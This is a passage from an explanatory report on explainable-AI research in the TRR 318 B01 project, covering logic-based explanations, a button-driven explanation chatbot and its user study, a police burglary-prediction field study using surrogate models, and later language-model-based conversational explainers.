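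People also ask why a conclusion does not follow. Logicians answer with abduction, which *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) defines as finding a hypothesis that, together with the background knowledge, entails a given observation, in this case the missing conclusion. If the bank's rule is that anyone with a regular income and a guarantor qualifies, and the graph records only the applicant's income, abduction returns "she has a guarantor". This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it concerns the bank's rules and records, not the behaviour of a trained model. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so *Why not?* (2025) adapts abduction to contradictory data by looking for hypotheses that make the conclusion hold in at least one repair, or in all of them. TRR 318's *Publications* also lists a 2026 paper by Koopmann, Mahmood,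 Ngonga Ngomo and Tiwari on contrastive explanations, which address why something holds in one case and not in another.

### From formulas to conversation

Together, these methods could answer several questions that a refused applicant or an auditor might ask. A class expression describes what the refused applicants have in common, an argument's attackers are the reasons against it, facets show whether a claim is open to dispute, and abduction identifies what is missing in an applicant's case. The answers can also change in response to an objection. If an auditor points out that an accepted applicant also has a car loan, a program can add that person to the negative examples and learn a new expression. ROCES is fast enough to do this between two turns of a conversation, so the user could help shape the explanation, as co-construction requires.

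Most users, however, cannot read the formulas, and translating them accurately is difficult. Kouagou and colleagues translated into English a formula that an earlier program had learned for carcinogenic compounds. The formula requires that a compound contain none of four kinds of atom. The compound must also have either at least three structures of a certain type, or both a positive Ames test (a laboratory test for mutations) and at least five bonds of certain types. The English sentence drops the brackets and reads "A and B or C and D". The formula classifies a compound that contains an excluded atom but has a positive Ames test and enough bonds as not carcinogenic, but someone who reads only the sentence could conclude the opposite.

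A good translation therefore has to preserve the grouping of the conditions, replace codes such as "Bond-7" with words the user knows, and report how well the expression fits. The phrase "if and only if" in the English version makes the result sound like a law of chemistry, although the program had only generalised from examples. Rohlfing and colleagues' theory implies that the wording should also depend on what the user has already understood.

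The group has worked on a simpler form of this task. DICE's list of TRR 318 publications includes *Enhancing Answers Verbalization using Large Language Models* (2024), by Vollmers, Sharma, Zahera and Ngonga Ngomo. Verbalising an answer means turning the result of a query, such as a name or a date, into a sentence. This is simpler than verbalising a class expression because a name has no brackets that the sentence could fail to convey. For a class expression, a system could guard against errors by translating its sentence back into logic and checking that the result picks out the same individuals as the original expression.

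No published study appears to have tested with users whether class expressions from NCES or ROCES, facets, or database repairs work as explanations. The experiments measured F1 and running time, and the work on repairs consists of proofs. It remains unknown whether people understand a class expression or would notice a bad one. TRR 318 does list user studies on related topics. Liedeker, Cimiano and colleagues evaluated argumentative explanations in medical diagnosis, and Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes compared numerical with verbal explanations.

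The formal link to B01 is also looser than the shared funding suggests. Paderborn University lists *Why not?* and the 2024 paper on argumentation and databases under B01, but its separate database entry for the project, *TRR 318; TP B01*, has four publications and none on class expressions or argumentation. The papers on ROCES and facets acknowledge TRR 318 as one of several funders, and DICE lists NCES among its TRR 318 publications.

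There is no sign that B01 built any of these methods into its dialogue system. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) describes that system, which uses feature attribution, counterfactuals, anchors and ceteris paribus explanations. These four types of explanation need only a model and its inputs, whereas a class expression also needs a knowledge graph, and an argumentation framework needs someone to supply the arguments. For B01's second phase, the DFG describes a dialogue architecture with several agents that will monitor users more closely, and mentions neither class expressions nor argumentation.

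## 2023 to 2026: the dialogue system and its tests on lay users and police analysts

In February 2023, members of the B01 team searched three databases for systems that explain automated decisions through dialogue (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond one-shot explanations*). The search returned 1,339 results. Removing duplicates left 1,177, screening the titles left 318, and screening the abstracts left 87 papers to read in full, of which the team kept 15.

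Almost all of the 15 systems had different use cases, from explaining a robot's route to recommending hotels, and most dealt with toy problems. Twelve were for people who use a model's predictions, and three were for people affected by them, such as applicants refused a loan. None was for regulators or managers. Most systems considered earlier turns of the conversation, but few adapted to the individual user, which Rohlfing and colleagues thought an explainer should do.

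The biggest gap was that developers usually asked users what they thought of a system without checking whether they understood the model any better. For example, users of TalkToModel, a well-known 2023 system that answers typed questions about a model, preferred it to a dashboard, but its developers did not rigorously test users' understanding, according to *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. The B01 team found only one earlier study that had objectively measured how an explanation interface affected understanding, and that study had not tested participants beforehand.

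### Seven questions to click on

B01's own system is a web page with a description of one person on the left, a chat window in the middle and a list of questions on the right. The user clicks on a question and the answer appears in the chat. One method is responsible for each answer:

| What the user can ask | Method | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Which attributes mattered most? | LIME | The three most important attributes |
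| Which mattered least? | LIME | The least important attributes |
| How strong was each attribute? | LIME | A chart of all contributions |
| What would have to be different to switch the prediction? | DiCE | Several possible changes |
| How much could change without switching it? | Anchors | Conditions that keep the prediction the same |
| What happens if only this attribute changes? | Ceteris paribus | The new values that would switch the prediction |
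| How is this attribute distributed in the data? | Statistics | The range and average, or a bar chart |

Suppose the model predicts that a person earns less than $50,000 a year. The user asks which attributes mattered most, and the chatbot ranks the person's investment outcome first. The user then asks what would happen if only that attribute changed, and the chatbot answers that a gain of more than $5,000 would switch the prediction.

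Users choose from a fixed set of questions and cannot type their own. The team estimated that understanding typed questions the way TalkToModel does would require about 40,000 example phrases for a new dataset, and fixed questions also ruled out misunderstandings. The system does not estimate what the user has understood, so it answers confused and confident users in the same way. It therefore lacks the monitoring and scaffolding that co-construction requires, and tests of it mainly measure whether choosing which questions to ask helps users.

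### Can users predict the model?

The team measured understanding with a simulation task, in which people predict the model's output. People can do this correctly without knowing how the model works internally.

A trial run with 80 computer science students used medical data on diabetes and went badly. Some students looked up the medical terms online or guessed, and many could not remember the numerical thresholds. For the main study, the team switched to census-style data on income, with mostly non-numerical attributes such as occupation. The model, a random forest, combined the votes of many decision trees to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

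The team recruited 200 people online in the UK and the US and assigned each to one of two conditions. The interactive group used the chat window. The static group got a report with all the explanations at once, in the same order as the list of questions. Both groups went through three phases:

1. In the initial test, participants judged the incomes of ten people without any help.
2. The learning phase had ten rounds. In each, participants guessed the model's prediction for one person, saw the actual prediction and explored or read the explanations. They then predicted the result for a slightly altered version of that person, with the changes highlighted.
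3. In the final test, they predicted the model's output for the ten people from the initial test, again without help.

The scores account for some people being harder to judge than others. The team used the standard one-parameter model, in which a participant with ability θ correctly judges a case of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). This probability is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and about 73 percent when ability is one unit higher.

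After exclusions, 54 people remained in the static group and 53 in the interactive group. The groups' initial scores did not differ significantly, but the interactive group did better on the final test. The published paper reports a Mann-Whitney U of 998 (p = 0.004), and the preprint reports averages of about 1,003 for U and 0.004 for p.

The U value of 998 is the number of pairs in which the static participant scored higher than the interactive one, with ties counting as half. Pairing every static participant with every interactive one gives 54 × 53 = 2,862 pairs, so the static participant scored higher in about 35 percent of them and the interactive participant in about 65 percent. This is a moderate advantage for the interactive group, since the expected share would be 50 percent if the interface made no difference.

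The reported p-values match a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test on the same U values gives p-values between 0.007 and 0.008. The groups did not differ significantly on the three other outcomes tested (understanding during the learning phase, self-rated understanding and confidence). Multiplying the two-sided p-value by four to account for the four comparisons still gives only about 0.03, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

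It is odd that the groups did not differ during the learning phase, when the interactive group had just asked its questions. The altered cases may have been so similar to the ones just explained that both groups could handle them. According to the preprint of *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, people in the static group often kept their original predictions in the final test, which suggests that many read the report without revising their ideas about the model. The groups rated their own understanding about equally, so a study that relied only on self-ratings would have missed the benefit of interaction.

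A more serious problem is that the analysis left out 93 of the 200 people recruited. Some were excluded for routine reasons, such as finishing implausibly fast or failing attention checks. But the team had also added an attribute called "Work Life Balance", which had no effect on the prediction, and excluded anyone who gave it as a reason for an answer in the final test. These people may have been inattentive, but they may also have misunderstood the model, and the test was supposed to measure understanding. The static report always listed the attribute as the least important, whereas interactive users only learned this if they asked. The rule could therefore have removed interactive users who asked too little, making that group's results look better. The final groups are almost equal in size, but the paper does not report how many people were excluded from each group or what the results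 would be with them included.

### What the questions contributed

Both groups had access to the same explanations, and the static group saw all of them, so more information cannot explain the interactive group's better scores. A longer report would probably not have brought the static group's scores up to the same level. Members of the interactive group saw less at a time, decided what to look at, and had to think of what they wanted to know. The team asks which of these differences matters. A third group could help answer this if its members received the same answers in the same order as someone in the interactive group, but did not choose them.

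The team also compared the participants with the highest and lowest final scores. The highest scorers asked more ceteris paribus questions, usually after asking which attributes mattered most. The lowest scorers more often started with ceteris paribus questions and stopped sooner. Both groups rated ceteris paribus answers as the least useful.

These patterns are hypotheses to test in another experiment. The published paper describes the two groups as the top and bottom 15 percent, but each had 15 members, and 15 percent of 53 is about eight. In the preprint, group membership depended on how much people had improved. The published version reports a correlation of 0.51 between final understanding and asking about specific attributes, whereas the preprint reports no significant correlation of this kind. Keenness may also lead participants both to ask more questions and to score higher.

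*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju 2025), a study from Delft, comes closer to separating the effect of conversation from the effect of choosing explanations. In the study, 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could open explanations on a dashboard, while others got them by choosing questions in a chat. Understanding and trust were only slightly higher with the chat than with the dashboard. Since dashboard users could also choose what to look at, much of the benefit in B01's experiment may have come from choosing, with the chat format adding less.

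Users of both interfaces also followed the AI's advice when they should not have. He and colleagues attribute this to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand more than they do. B01's experiment could not detect such overreliance because participants predicted the model's output but never had to decide whether it was right, and people who can predict a model may still fail to notice its mistakes.

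The evidence for conversation is stronger when users can ask anything. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. One group discussed explanations of image classifiers with EMCEE, a model they had trained for such conversations. Another talked to the general-purpose model that EMCEE was based on, and the third reviewed written material. The EMCEE group improved most in comprehension, trust and acceptance. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* had found benefits from talking to a human expert, and this study extends that result to a machine. But the conversations could supply background that the written material lacked, so the extra information may have helped. The quality of the answers also mattered, since the group using the general-purpose model improved less despite having the same freedom to ask.

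### Police analysts and a stand-in model

B01 next took its system to people who use predictions in their work. The police of North Rhine-Westphalia use SKALA, a system that predicts each week which residential quarters face a higher risk of burglary. Regional analysts evaluate the predictions and forward them, and patrols may then visit those quarters more often. The predictions came without automatic explanations.

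In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues report on visits to three police departments in early 2025. One researcher watched four analysts handle the week's predictions and interviewed them. A few weeks later, each analyst used an adapted version of B01's system for about an hour and then discussed it. The team chose not to take quantitative measurements because there were so few participants.

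For compliance reasons, the team had no access to SKALA's model, a random forest. They instead trained surrogate models on historical data to imitate its labels, using 10 of the 120 available attributes and merging the two risk levels into one. The surrogates imitated SKALA poorly on at-risk quarters. In some regions, recall was 0.25 and precision about 0.63, so for every 100 at-risk quarters, a surrogate found 25 and wrongly flagged about 15 others. In other regions, recall was 0.51 and precision 0.22, so a surrogate found 51 and wrongly flagged about 180.

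When SKALA marks a quarter as risky and the surrogate does not, the system explains a prediction that SKALA never made. Even when their predictions match, the reasons behind them may differ. The explanations also can never include an attribute outside the chosen ten. Counterfactuals lose their main advantage because the researchers could check them only by rerunning the surrogate. An answer such as "with two fewer burglaries last month, this quarter would not be at risk" might be true of the surrogate but not of SKALA.

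The analysts liked the system overall, partly because it showed them crime figures they had not been able to see before. Two said it improved their understanding of the model, while another could not connect the system's answers with their own idea of how SKALA works. One wanted to know why an area had not been marked as risky. The question based on anchors made little sense to the analysts, and some struggled with counterfactuals even when the wording was clear. They suggested adding a text box for sending open questions to the SKALA team.

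Beer and colleagues identified 58 passages in which analysts had or described difficulties, and found two kinds of mismatch. The first was in language. The model uses figures such as the average time between offences within a certain radius, while the analysts think about motorways, seasons and what burglars want. One analyst's example of a good explanation was that a quarter is safe because its residents cannot afford expensive watches. The second mismatch was in relevance. Analysts distinguished between what interested them personally and what they needed for their work, and much of the statistical detail seemed to them a matter for the SKALA team.

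The watch example also shows the risk of a better-sounding explanation. It describes motives, which are not part of a model that works from the timing and number of past offences. A system that gave this explanation would satisfy the analyst with something made up. Putting the attributes into ordinary words ("burglaries here have been coming closer together") would be safer but would still leave out the causes the analysts were looking for.

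The field study also found an effect on the organisation, which the researchers describe with Luhmann's term "uncertainty absorption". One unit decides on incomplete information and passes on only the decision, so the next unit can act without reopening the matter. SKALA does this for the analysts when it marks a quarter as risky. An explanation shows them the basis of the prediction, including the uncertainty that the risk label had hidden. An analyst who finds the basis weak has to decide whether to forward the prediction, and somebody has to be responsible for that decision. This may be a good reason to provide explanations, since a police force can send patrols to the wrong streets, but it also makes the analysts' job harder.

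As the researchers argue, the difficulties with statistical attributes probably also apply to the real model, since the surrogate's attributes came from the same data. The difficulties with counterfactuals may not apply, because a surrogate that imitates the real model poorly can produce strange counterfactuals. The study also does not show whether the explanations led to better decisions.

### From buttons to free conversation

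The open questions the analysts wanted are now easier to support than when B01 chose buttons. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model in place of TalkToModel's original conversation component and kept the explanation methods unchanged. The language model reads the question and the conversation so far, picks one of 11 functions, such as "explain why not", and fills in the details, asking the user for any that are missing. It then runs the function and puts the result into words. Without training on example phrases, the new version handled follow-up questions in which the original TalkToModel could fail to identify what "it" referred to.

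Thirty lay users tried both versions. With the language model version, they answered 92.1 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 59.0 percent with the original, and needed 1.32 turns per correct answer instead of 2.70. Eighty percent preferred the language model version. Users could get the answers from the system while talking to it, so the scores measure how well they could extract information. B01's final test was harder in this respect, because participants had to predict the model's output after the explanations were gone.

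Free conversation also brings back the risk of wrong answers, which B01 had avoided with fixed replies. In two tests with 71 questions in all, SimXAI's answers matched the output of the explanation methods 91.5 and 93.6 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues stress that a faithful answer can still mislead if the explanation method itself is wrong. In the police study, a fluent assistant would have made it easier to get explanations of the wrong model. In the Delft experiment, people relied on the AI even more when a language model ran the conversation.

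B01 has been moving towards systems that adapt to the user. *Dialogue-Based XAI Approaches* (Mindlin and Cimiano, 2025) explored the range between static explanations and free-form chat. A wider group from TRR 318 had already outlined a design in *Towards a Computational Architecture for Co-Constructive Explainable Systems* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues, 2024). It draws on MAPE-K, a scheme from self-adapting software in which a program monitors its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. In an explanation system, monitoring would detect signs of confusion, analysis would update the estimate of what the user understands, and planning would choose the next explanation. *Towards Co-Constructed Explanations* (Mindlin, Booshehri and Cimiano, 2025) then presented a conversational system in which several software agents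 reason about how to adapt an explanation.

B01's second phase builds on this work with a planned multi-agent system for monitoring users. According to Paderborn University, the project will also consider roles, structures and ways of communicating within organisations. The police study supports this plan, since a patrol officer, an analyst and a member of the SKALA team would need different answers about the same quarter.

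Monitoring may not help even if questions do, and Fichtel and colleagues found no measurable gain when they told a language model to monitor and scaffold. B01 could test the effect of monitoring by giving some users the full system and others the same system without monitoring, then asking both groups to predict the model's outputs. For the police, B01 would also need access to SKALA's own model, or a much closer imitation, so that what analysts learn applies to the predictions they actually receive.
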